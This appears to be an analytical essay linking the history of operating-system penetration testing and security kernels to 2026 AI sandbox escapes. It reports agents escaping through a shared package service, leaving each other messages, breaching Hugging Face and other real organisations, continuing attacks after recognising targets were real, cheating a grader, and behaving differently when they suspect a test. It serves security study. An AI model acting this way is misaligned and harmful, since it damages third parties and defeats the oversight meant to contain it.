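The five engines had 11 published flaws between them in two years, compared with about 3,500 in the Linux kernel, although a sandbox may block access to much of the kernel. One engine had none, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not count this in its favour, because its developers did no automated testing for such flaws and no academic study had examined it. Landwehr and colleagues had given a similar warning about systems missing from their catalogue, most of which had received less testing or publicity.

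A program can also have good security documents and poor code. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), researchers attacked several AI agent programs and found at least one serious vulnerability in each. OpenClaw had a formal threat model (a written account of the attacks it should resist) and some basic enforcement of its rules. Every attack in the study still worked against it, and the researchers found "blatant gaps" between its documented security plans and its code.

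## Security kernels, government ratings and proofs

By the mid-1970s the US military had good grounds to reject the commercial systems it had tested, but it had none it could approve for an open environment. Certification required positive evidence that a system was secure, which a long list of repairs did not provide. Some of the people who had broken into Multics, and some who had built it, tried to make the critical software small enough to check completely.

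### A kernel small enough to check

Schroeder (1975), who worked on Multics at MIT, argued in *Security Kernel Evaluation for Multics* that finding and patching flaws could not be enough, because no test can show that none remain. He thought that calling a system secure required a logical argument that the finished system matched its specification. The existing supervisor was too large for anyone to make that argument, but he saw no reason why all of it had to be trustworthy.

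Schroeder decided whether a function belonged in the kernel by asking whether one user's program could affect another's through it. A file directory belongs there, because one user can add a file and another can see it. A routine that calculates square roots does not, even if everyone runs the same copy, because each user's numbers stay separate. A bug in the routine can spoil only the work of the person using it.

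Schroeder, Clark and colleagues (1977), in *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project*, described how MIT applied this idea. They started with 54,000 lines of source code that could compromise security, which perhaps a hundred programmers or more had worked on. Some of this code was in the supervisor only because calls between rings had been slow on the 645. One example was the dynamic linker, which connects a running program to the other programs it needs. It had to read files that users had prepared, and accidents had shown that a malformed file could make it malfunction while it had the supervisor's privileges. Moving it out removed 2,000 lines from the kernel and 11% of the entry points that users could call. Of the 10,000 lines that handled logins and accounts, fewer than 1,000 had to stay.

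Multics did not let users learn whether a private directory existed. But the code that followed a file name from directory to directory had been moved out of the kernel and now ran with the user's own privileges. The kernel had to return invented identifiers for directories that did not exist, so that users could not tell them from real ones.

The remaining code had circular dependencies. To check a large program one module at a time, an auditor must be able to assume that the modules underneath are correct. In Multics, the memory manager relied on the scheduler to run another program while data came in from disk. The scheduler in turn kept its records of idle programs in memory that the memory manager controlled, so an auditor could not finish checking either one first. The MIT group worked out a design without circular dependencies, which required small additions to the processor.

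If Honeywell had adopted every proposal, the kernel would have shrunk to about 26,000 lines. Of the 28,000 lines saved, 12,000 were based on trial versions and the rest were estimates. The group had hoped for a bigger reduction, and 26,000 lines was still a lot to audit. Schroeder and colleagues expected no significant loss of speed. But Van Vleck, in *B2 Security Evaluation*, recalls a noticeable loss and says that Honeywell never had the resources to put the changes into the product.

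The plan for approving the finished kernel combined four kinds of check. Programmers would prove whatever parts the available methods could handle. At least two small teams would read every statement and report anything they could not understand. Engineers would trace failures during ordinary use to see whether they began in the kernel. A tiger team would try to break in. Schroeder and colleagues did not expect any one of these to establish the kernel's integrity, but hoped the four together would give more confidence than anyone had yet had in a full-scale system.

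The project stopped before a tiger team could test its kernel. According to Karger and Schell, Air Force Systems Command ordered an end to the Air Force's computer security work in August 1976, and the MIT report dates the suspension of the kernel project to October. Lipner writes that some senior Air Force officials believed industry would solve any problem worth solving, and that headquarters never fully supported the funding. The project produced good evidence that engineers could simplify a real supervisor, but none about whether a tiger team could have broken the result.

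### The Orange Book

Walker, who had moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, pushed a different plan. The government would publish criteria, manufacturers would build products to meet them, and government experts would rate the products. In 1981 the Department of Defense set up a centre for this at the National Security Agency, with Schell as deputy director. The centre later became the National Computer Security Center.

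The Center published the Orange Book in August 1983, and the Department of Defense (1985) reissued it as a standard. It distinguishes discretionary control, in which the owner of a file decides who may use it, from mandatory control, in which the system labels every file with its classification and enforces the labels whatever the owner wants. Mandatory control stops people from reading above their clearance and stops a program that has read Top Secret data from writing to a file with a lower label.

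| Class | What the system offers | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| D | Too little for any higher class | None |
| C1 | Discretionary control | Tests of the security features and a search for obvious ways round them |
| C2 | Records of what each user does; no old data left in reused storage | As for C1, with the new features included |
| B1 | Mandatory control over labelled files | Expert analysis of the design documents, source code and compiled code |
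| B2 | Mandatory control over everything users can reach | A formal model of the security policy, a full description of the interface, and a penetration test that finds the system "relatively resistant" |
| B3 | A security-enforcing part with everything inessential removed | A stricter penetration test, which may find no design flaws and only a few coding flaws |
| A1 | The same functions as B3 | A formal specification, with proof that it obeys the policy model |

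The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report Honeywell Multics MR11.0* (1986) describes two phases of evaluation. In the first, evaluators studied the manufacturer's design documents without using the system, and wrote an assessment that only the manufacturer and the Center could see. A rating required the second phase, in which evaluators tested the finished product. For a rating of B2 or higher, they also had to try to break into it, however good its formal model was.

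Even class A1 required formal proofs only about the specification, and developers could argue informally that the code matched it. Lipner records that early drafts included a higher class, A2, which would have required proof down to the source code. The final version kept it only as a section of ideas for the future.

The Department of Defense also warned that a rating was not certification. The rating described a product, and anyone who wanted to use it for classified work still had to have the whole installation assessed for that purpose.

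### How Multics earned its B2 rating

Multics received a B2 rating on 1 September 1985, two years and nine months after the evaluation began in December 1982. Some sources date the rating to 1986 because the Center published its report on 1 June of that year.

Multics was always likely to pass its B2 evaluation, because the Orange Book had based that class on the Air Force's version of Multics. Olin Sibert, a Multics expert who joined the evaluation team, told Van Vleck that a pass was "clearly the intended outcome". The rating alone is therefore weak evidence of security, but the evaluators' findings are much more informative.

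In *A B2 Security Evaluation for Multics*, Pozzo and Margulies (1984) listed many problems for Honeywell to correct. The core of the supervisor recorded refused attempts to reach a file but not successful ones. Operators did not have to identify themselves. Honeywell had no set of tests for checking that the system worked as described, no written procedure for controlling changes, and too little design documentation to satisfy the evaluators. Pozzo and Margulies warned that Multics would fall to class C unless Honeywell corrected these problems.

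David Bell, who had devised the formal model with Leonard LaPadula, found nothing connecting the Multics design documents to the model they cited. He drafted a list matching each function to the model's rules. The designers corrected his mistakes and added user-callable functions that the documents had left out.

Honeywell also had to search for covert channels, which pass information through side effects. For example, a program that has read a Top Secret file could repeatedly fill and free disk space while an uncleared user's program checks how much is left. Honeywell found 41 such channels and closed or slowed the ten that could carry more than 100 bits a second.

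Penetration testing ran from February to July 1984 and followed Weissman's method. Sibert was highly confident that the team would find nothing serious, and most of his colleagues agreed. He knew the design principles, trusted the architecture and had seen how much attention the developers paid to security. The team spent its first day suggesting possible flaws. That evening Sibert wrote a program that made the supervisor accept a forged directory entry, which let him create his own gate into ring 0. He demonstrated it to his colleagues the next day.

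The team eventually found five flaws that would each let a user take over the whole system. One was in a routine that took a ring number from its caller and used it to decide where in a table to write. The routine checked whether the number was too low but not whether it was too high, so a caller could supply a large number and make it write beyond the end of the table. The team also found many cases in which the supervisor read a user's data twice and could get different values. Forsdick and Reed had searched for this same mistake ten years earlier.

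The National Computer Security Center reported that the team had suggested 106 flaws, investigated 84 and confirmed 70, about three-quarters of which were not meaningfully exploitable. The remaining flaws, roughly 17, fit Sibert's memory of five critical flaws and a dozen or so minor ones. The Center did not mention in its summary that any of them gave complete control. Later tests of the system's ordinary functions exposed about 72 more flaws, also mostly harmless.

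According to the Center, none of the 70 flaws was in the design, and most were simple programming errors. In Landwehr's collection, by contrast, 44% of the flaws were in the design. Engineers had been improving the Multics design for nearly twenty years, so they had probably removed most of its flaws. Evaluators who admired the architecture may also have counted borderline cases as coding errors. Even so, Sibert's prediction was a fair test of confidence based mainly on a design. He was wrong about whether anyone could break in, though he still thought afterwards that he had been right about the architecture.

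Multics may have become harder to attack since the 1970s. Sibert estimates that his team's search took one to two person-years, or roughly 400 to 800 hours per critical flaw. Karger and Schell had spent 257 hours on four flaws and the tools to exploit them, or about 64 hours per flaw. The comparison is rough because Sibert's figure is a recollection and his team searched more widely. The average is also a poor measure of security, because an attacker needs only one flaw and Sibert found his first in a day.

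The evaluators did not consider these break-ins a serious obstacle to the rating, because the repairs were easy. They worried more about the missing features, which violated explicit requirements. Marvin Schaefer, one of the Center's senior staff, recalls that he and his colleagues had expected more than one attack on a B2 version of Multics to succeed. They never took "relatively resistant to penetration" to mean that a competent tiger team would fail.

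The Orange Book required evaluators to retest a system after its repairs. The Center's report says that the team examined the corrections, but Sibert does not remember any deliberate retesting and says that most of the repairs seemed obvious. The rating also assumed that customers had installed a package of critical fixes, which Honeywell made available only in February 1986, five months after the award. Sibert says the team made many compromises and accepted promises of further tests and documents. Honeywell cancelled Multics in June 1986, and the promised work was never done.

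### The top-rated kernels

Engineers built small kernels in the 1980s. SCOMP, a secure minicomputer that Honeywell had begun as part of the Air Force's kernel programme, earned an A1 rating. So did GEMSOS, a kernel for the x86 processors used in ordinary personal computers. Karger and Schell report that a system based on GEMSOS successfully managed the security of private network connections over the open Internet. Schell helped design GEMSOS, and he and Karger give no results from attacks on it.

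The Digital Equipment Corporation designed its VAX VMM security kernel for class A1 as well. It ran existing operating systems in virtual machines, so only the kernel underneath had to keep users apart. Karger, who worked on it, considered it proof that a kernel could support a full commercial system and its applications. But Digital cancelled the product in 1990, before it earned a rating.

Lipner attributes the cancellation to a lack of customers. Van Vleck adds that Digital would have had to pay for the development and evaluation of networking and graphics, which buyers had come to expect. Between 1984 and 1998 the Center completed 76 evaluations, including repeat evaluations of the same products. Only 15 were at class B2 or above, and four of those were at A1.

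The rating process itself discouraged manufacturers. The people who wrote the Orange Book understood its terms in the same way because they had worked together for years, but the evaluators had only the text. IBM expected a C2 rating for its RACF security software and received a C1, because the product did not ensure that new files contained no data from deleted ones. Earl Boebert, who had managed Honeywell's special Multics projects, describes "criteria creep", in which evaluators read the same requirements more strictly as attackers improved, so each manufacturer had to spend more than the last to earn the same rating.

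Few customers wanted mandatory controls. The Naval Research Laboratory tried them in a military message system and found the system almost unusable, because people constantly had to move information between security levels. By the late 1980s the government had turned to promoting class C2, which most manufacturers could reach with their standard products.

In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products did no better than the rest. By then an international scheme called the Common Criteria was replacing the Orange Book. In 2014 its US branch announced that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost. This record is good evidence against evaluations that consist largely of paperwork. Lipner describes manufacturers hiring people to write design documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the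 programmers. The record is much weaker evidence against kernels like GEMSOS, because so few people used them.

### Proving the code

The MIT group had wanted to prove its kernel correct but judged that the methods of 1977 could not handle so large a program. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), a team in Australia, reported a machine-checked proof that a smaller but complete operating system kernel, also called seL4, matches its specification. It has about 8,700 lines of C, a third of what MIT had planned for Multics. It is this small because it leaves files, networks and most control of devices to programs outside it.

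The team wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel function should do and a detailed specification of how to do it. They proved that the C code follows the detailed specification and that the detailed specification follows the abstract one. The proof checker Isabelle verified every step. If the proof's assumptions hold, the C code can therefore never do anything the abstract specification rules out, whatever calls a hostile program makes.

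The proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into reusable tools and methods. The work exposed 160 mistakes in the C code. Testing, early use and automated analysis had found only 16 of them.

Klein and colleagues assumed that the processor works as its manual describes. The field modification to the 645 would have broken this assumption, making any proof about the Multics code useless even though the proof itself remained valid. They also assumed that the compiler was correct, which left room for a compiler trap door, although later work checked the compiled code against the C source for some processors. They did not verify the start-up code, which sets the initial permissions. If that code wrongly gave one program access to another's memory, the kernel would continue to allow that access.

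The proof does not cover timing either. Two programs that share a processor also share its cache, a small store of recently used data, so each can affect how fast the other runs. A program may therefore learn something about another's secrets by timing its own work. Later researchers proved that seL4 can keep programs' information separate, but that proof also leaves out timing.

A program checks every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. But people still have to decide whether the proved property is the one they need, and some properties are much narrower than the one proved for seL4.

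Suppose someone proves that a test program built from a software library (code that other programs use) cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This would be useful, because attackers often use memory errors to take control of programs. But the proof would not cover larger inputs or other programs that use the library, and it would not show that the library gives correct answers.

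### Design, code and what lies outside both

The faulty Multics routine that accepted a ring number shows how proving code differs from reviewing a design. A reviewer would have read that the routine checks the number before using it and had no reason to object. Someone trying to prove that the routine writes only inside its table would have got stuck at the line with the mistake, because the statement is false without an upper limit on the number. This would have happened even if nobody had thought of trying a large number.

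Design reviewers can judge whether a specification is sensible, which a proof of code can't establish. If a specification included the old Multics rule that anyone who could send a user mail could also delete it, a proof would only confirm that the code allowed this.

Neither method prevents every danger. Schroeder pointed out that a correct kernel prevents unauthorised actions, but that some harmful actions are authorised. If a user borrows a program from a colleague and it secretly deletes the user's files, the kernel will allow this because the program is running with the user's permissions. The user can reduce the risk by running the program in a separate domain with fewer permissions, but someone has to choose those permissions correctly.

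A system's security also depends on how people install and run it. The Center rated Multics only on listed hardware and in the most secure configuration that its manual described, and left the network software out of the evaluation. If an administrator chose other settings or connected the machine to a network, the rating no longer applied. Even a perfectly designed and fully proven kernel will let a program read a password file if an operator gives it access by mistake.

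## What incidents and tests have shown about AI sandboxes

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests that their developers had meant to seal off. Some agents got out through an internet connection left open by mistake, while others exploited software flaws. The companies involved have published detailed accounts of both kinds of escape, and researchers have begun to measure how often a model will leave a weak sandbox.

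### From an OpenAI test to Hugging Face

OpenAI measures how well its models can attack software so that it can choose suitable safeguards before release. In one such test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a weakness in a program to obtain a hidden answer. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block this sort of work and relied mainly on the sandbox to keep the attacks inside the test.

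OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the sandbox was meant to prevent uncontrolled outside connections, visits to forbidden sites, and network activity that staff could not trace. Each agent worked in its own container. Agents often needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service, a copy of Artifactory, which could fetch software from the internet for them.

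The package service had the same weakness as the supervisor of a 1970s time-sharing system. It had access that the agents lacked and acted on their requests, so any flaw in how it checked those requests could give them its access. Many agents also shared a password for the service and could store files there, so agents that were supposed to work alone could leave messages for one another.

The escape attempts began in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May an agent whose task depended on online files it could not reach tried to get out of its sandbox through the package service, but failed. By 13 May other agents were exchanging notes on the service, using only the access OpenAI had given them. On 26 May agents exploited a flaw in the service and reached the internet.

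On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the service to pass messages. They advised that the test did not need to stop. By then the agents had exploited another flaw to become administrators of the service. On 4 July their traffic crashed the service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although people elsewhere in the company had seen it twice.

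OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew the shared password from new work, blocked the functions the agents had exploited, and resumed its tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a separate flaw. Tiger teams had similarly broken into GCOS after it was repaired.

On 9 July two agents independently took full control of the virtual machines that held their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls, a second barrier, stopped one of them from reaching the internet directly, but the agent got round them through the package service, which OpenAI had exempted from the controls.

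The agents then targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because it might have the answers to their test. Between 10 and 13 July, they broke in using previously unknown flaws in its software and passwords that people had accidentally exposed online. They ran programs on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity involving the package service. The following day staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and realised that they were investigating the incident Hugging Face had disclosed.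 This was 55 days after agents first used the package service to reach the internet.

Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticised OpenAI in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* for rebuilding the crashed service without repairing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. On 19 July agents used that flaw to take over the underlying machine, and then gained administrator control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers. The criticism seems fair, since OpenAI itself describes the flaw as public and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

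The weaknesses entered at several stages. The package service was another company's product, and at least one of its flaws looks like an implementation mistake. The service granted administrator rights without properly checking the request, which is another case of incomplete parameter validation. OpenAI's decision to give separate agents one shared service and one password was a weakness in the sandbox's design. Leaving the kernel unrepaired was an operational failure.

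OpenAI removed the package service from its research environment. It put every agent's work in a small virtual machine, and at first blocked all outgoing connections. It also shut down the unreleased model that had done most of the damage. For the longer term, it plans to add several independent barriers, monitor more closely, and have AI agents regularly attack the environment, since people often open gaps by accident when they change a system. METR, an independent evaluation group, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also investigated the models' behaviour in the incident and published their own report in August 2026.

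The problem continued after the July repairs. Green reports that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent reached a remote chatbot.

### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded to OpenAI's disclosure by searching its own records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of those runs, which made up three incidents.

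All six were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the test environment, which was supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that there was none, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was open.

In four runs, a model called Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so it was available. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

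The models responded differently to signs that a target was real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, and that publishing the software would then be wrong, but it convinced itself otherwise. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic saw a possible improvement from older to newer models, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

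The weakness came from how the sandbox was configured, so no model had to defeat the sandbox. Testing the connection before the exercise would probably have revealed the problem. The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, until Anthropic identified it on 24 July. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the intrusion.

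Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed for even longer. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 carried out an attack while working in an environment that came from the same partner and had the same mistake. Anthropic's first search had left out a set of records that turned out to involve internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August, while collecting material for METR to review.

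Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. It is much better evidence than the first search, but finding the four again was an easy test because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The search would still have missed any attack that left no sign the initial scan could detect.

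Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, as soon as it found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic now requires outside partners to check the isolation before every test, keep cybersecurity tests offline by default, and watch what the models do. Anthropic has since moved its riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes and set unreleased models to look for ways out of them. Its review of recent internal tests found that models had exploited several misconfigurations but had not broken through the sandbox boundary to reach anything outside without permission.

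### Misconfigurations or exploited flaws

Commentators have drawn different conclusions about how agents got out. The Coalition for Secure AI looked at a wider set of incidents and wrote that in most of them the agent used network access that people had provided deliberately or left open by mistake, rather than escaping a sandbox. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), written the day after OpenAI's disclosure, stressed that the attack had required at least three previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's later reports describe at least five, counting those in Hugging Face's software.

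Both are right about the cases they describe. The table also includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models.

| Incident | How agents reached the outside | Stage of entry | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Unknown flaws in a shared package service | Implementation, and a design that gave agents a shared route out | Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days |
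| OpenAI's agents take over a research cluster | A public flaw that OpenAI had not repaired | Operation | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the same day |
| Claude attacks four sets of real systems | An internet connection left open | Configuration | Anthropic searched old records, up to seven months later |
| Agents exceed their task in a UK AISI test | Internet access that the testers had allowed | No flaw in the barrier; a deliberate choice | UK AISI reported it nine days after the test began |

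In the UK AISI case, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. This was not a sandbox failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the Institute had deliberately enabled internet access, which was then its normal practice.

In an account of its outside evaluations, OpenAI reports a total of 19 events, two of which involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol. It adds that the instructions named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not. Only an instruction therefore kept the agents away from those systems. The Institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

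In a report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that an outside tester saw the model exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files beyond its environment. The company rated the incident as low severity. It happened during external testing, so it does not contradict the review that found no breach of Anthropic's own boundary.

Anthropic argued that its first three incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. This describes how Claude reached the internet well, but it doesn't excuse everything Claude did there. Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real. The harm would not have happened if the connection had been closed or the model had stopped.

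### Siren

A sandbox can hold because the agent cannot get out or because it does not try. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) studied the second possibility at Anthropic in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. Their test, Siren, gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish, such as a password or a file.

*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes Siren, a test with 26 weakened environments built from containers, virtual machines and similar tools. Combining these with different tasks and pressures produced more than 1,700 scenarios, and every model faced the same set. Nothing in the instructions tells the model that it may leave. Some scenarios add a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure.

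Siren measures three things, which Yang (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report, distinguishes:

- Reaching outside means accessing, or trying to access, something beyond the sandbox.
- Use means making use of what is there.
- Misaligned use means using it when no reasonable reading of the task would allow that.

Suppose a model has to repair a program and lacks a password it needs. If it looks beyond the sandbox and finds one, it has reached outside, even if it then reports the gap and doesn't use the password.

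The newest models Anthropic tested, Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but misaligned use occurred in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate of misaligned use was much higher for two older models, at 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

All the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, and the scenarios were designed to elicit sandbox escapes. The rates therefore do not predict how often an agent will leave its sandbox in ordinary work, but they are more useful for comparing models and testing precautions.

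The researchers' most effective single precaution was telling the model what kind of sandbox it was in and giving it six rules, including one to stop and report when a task needed something the model did not have. This reduced reaching outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. Yang reports that the newest models' rates fell to about 2% or less. Those rates had started at 21% or more, so they must have fallen by roughly nine-tenths, and the weaker reductions probably came from the older models.

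Faisal also reports which parts of the original instructions encouraged models to reach outside the sandbox. Removing deadlines and warnings changed how often they did so by no more than six percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. People often write such instructions for ordinary reasons, without thinking of them as permission to leave a sandbox.

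The other two precautions were a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and "auto mode", which checks an agent's actions before they run. The reporting tool alone reduced the rate of reaching outside by 7 to 33 percentage points. With all three precautions together, models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

The roughly 1,700 scenarios reused the same 26 environments, so they were not independent. Even if they had been, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 570. A company that runs millions of agent tasks could see rare failures that a test of this size would miss, although most of its tasks would offer less temptation.

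Siren cannot support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules are more effective than any barrier, because O'Rahilly and Kaviani weakened every barrier before the test began. According to Yang, Anthropic warned that its precautions do not replace correct configuration and the repair of flaws.

### Why one report gives 3% and another a third

In November 2026 Anthropic also published much lower figures for some of the same models: 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. These figures measure how often a model used material from outside the sandbox and exclude cases in which it only looked or tried to look, so they don't contradict the finding that models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

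Faisal says the figures also come from a separate test with more than 1,800 scenarios. They can't simply be added to or subtracted from Siren's, but they are in the order one would expect. For Mythos 5.2, the 3.1% for use lies between Siren's range for reaching outside and its range for misaligned use. For Mythos 5, the 39% is higher than the 25.8% for misaligned use.

The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four cases in 1,800 scenarios, which is too small to mean much. The gap between either of them and Mythos 5 is more than tenfold. The sandboxes were no stronger for the newer models, so the change must have been in what the models did.

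Yang reports that Anthropic has not fully established the reason. Training examples about respecting boundaries may have helped. OpenAI found evidence that training can also have the opposite effect. During one training run that contributed to its unreleased model, agents increasingly tampered with or probed systems beyond their task. Sometimes they succeeded this way and received a reward, which made them more likely to do it again.

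Difficult tasks made this worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in.

As in Siren, instructions had a large effect. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary.

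### Whether models can get out

Siren provides little evidence about whether a model could leave a properly built sandbox. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* tests that ability more directly. It introduces SandboxEscapeBench, in which an agent tries to break out of a container of the kind many developers use for AI agents. The agent can run commands inside the container and is explicitly told to get out, so the test does not depend on whether it would have chosen to try.

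A sandbox escape test has to be safe even when the agent escapes. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* describes a test that puts the target container inside a second sandbox. This outer sandbox has no known vulnerabilities and holds the hidden data that proves an escape. The challenges cover several kinds of weakness, including misconfiguration and wrongly allocated privileges.

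UK AISI's *SandboxBench* is a related set of 15 challenges. Eight involve breaking out of a container, three involve sending data past a network filter, and four involve finding passwords or other secrets that the testers planted.

When a model escapes a sandbox in a test, it shows that it can exploit a particular weakness, which gives the sandbox's owner good reason to remove that weakness. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the sandbox is secure, as it is when a tiger team fails to break into an operating system. Tests with planted weaknesses also cannot measure how well a model finds flaws that the testers do not know about.

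In the OpenAI incident, OpenAI's agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems, and two of the agents independently took control of the machines around their sandboxes. Epoch AI argued that this was not surprising, since expert assessments and existing tests had suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack.

The agents had advantages that a lone attacker would lack. They shared discoveries across separate test runs, and some had far more computing time than OpenAI gives to customers. Tests that put one agent in one container may understate the risk, because an agent that fails alone may succeed after others have left it a password or half of the solution.

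### When a model suspects a test

A model that suspects a test may behave more carefully. claudenews (2026), in *When an agent can escape*, a commentary on Siren, repeats Anthropic's warning that this could explain some of the newer models' caution. If so, their true rate of misusing what they find is higher than 0.6% to 1.6%. Comparing older and newer models would also be unreliable, because the newer ones might be better at recognising tests.

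Suspecting a test can also make behaviour worse. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude attacked real organisations largely because it took them for part of a simulation. Mythos 5 even treated signs of the real internet as evidence that someone had staged the environment. A model could do well in Siren because it is careful when it thinks someone is watching, and still cause such an incident when it takes real systems for simulated ones.

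OpenAI's agents knew that they were in a test, and this also encouraged them. Most had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. But they had read about ExploitGym online and expected the grader to check how they had found the answers, so they kept attacking Hugging Face in search of a solution that would look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the grader did not make that check, so the extra attacks gained them nothing.

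It is difficult for testers to make a sandbox look like an ordinary workplace. In UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put the agent program OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. OpenClaw still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

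## How far the history supports distrust of design review alone

A developer can design a sandbox carefully and still not know whether it will contain a capable agent. The tiger teams' record gives reasons to doubt any assurance based on design alone. The strength of those reasons is harder to judge, partly because today's systems differ from those of the 1970s and partly because leading developers no longer claim that a good design is enough.

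### What developers offer as evidence

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains why the company trusts the sandboxes around three of its products. Most of the evidence comes from experience. Anthropic uses standard isolation software that others have attacked for years, and it published one sandbox's code for outsiders to inspect. It also accepts flaw reports from outside researchers, runs attack exercises against its own staff, and describes what broke. O'Rahilly and Kaviani add that Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before deployment.

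After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It is also building AI agents that will repeatedly attack its research environment. But OpenAI already ran attack exercises before the incident, so it wasn't relying on design review alone when its agents got out. The incident is therefore a reason to distrust design review combined with attack exercises, as well as design review alone.

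Laws and standards require less specific evidence. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and protect the models against cyberattack, but it sets no test that a sandbox must pass. For wider guidance, Anthropic refers readers to a project on agent identity at the US standards agency NIST, advice on AI agents from six government agencies, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and a company could meet it without anyone attacking a particular sandbox. None of these is a rating scheme like the Orange Book, which required an outside team to try to break into a product before it could earn a B2 rating.

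So it is hard to find anyone who defends design review alone as a policy. People still rely on it, or on less, when they start a particular run. Anthropic told Claude that its test environment had no internet connection, relying on its arrangement with the partner who built the environment. Nobody reviewed that plan or tested the connection first.

### The argument from the 1970s

The case against relying on a design review combines four claims:

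1. Tiger teams broke into systems whose designers had made security a main goal, and did so with little effort.
2. Many of the flaws entered after the design.
3. AI sandboxes are also large, change often, and depend on settings that people choose by hand.
4. An agent inside a sandbox may be able to search for flaws as well as a 1970s tiger team did.

If all four are true, approval of a sandbox's design is weak evidence that the sandbox will contain the AI. Because the argument is an analogy, an operator can't use it to estimate how likely a given sandbox is to fail.

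### How many good designs failed

There are very few published cases in which someone judged a design and a team then attacked the finished system. The clearest is from 1984, when Olin Sibert was confident that Multics had no serious flaws and then broke into it within a day. A joint team's approval of the Multics design in the 1970s is a weaker example, because it assumed extra controls that the system did not yet have when Karger and Schell attacked it. Both cases involve a single operating system. Michigan's designers meant their system to withstand a user who had read all its code, but twelve students took it over in a semester. However, nobody had published a formal review of that design beforehand.

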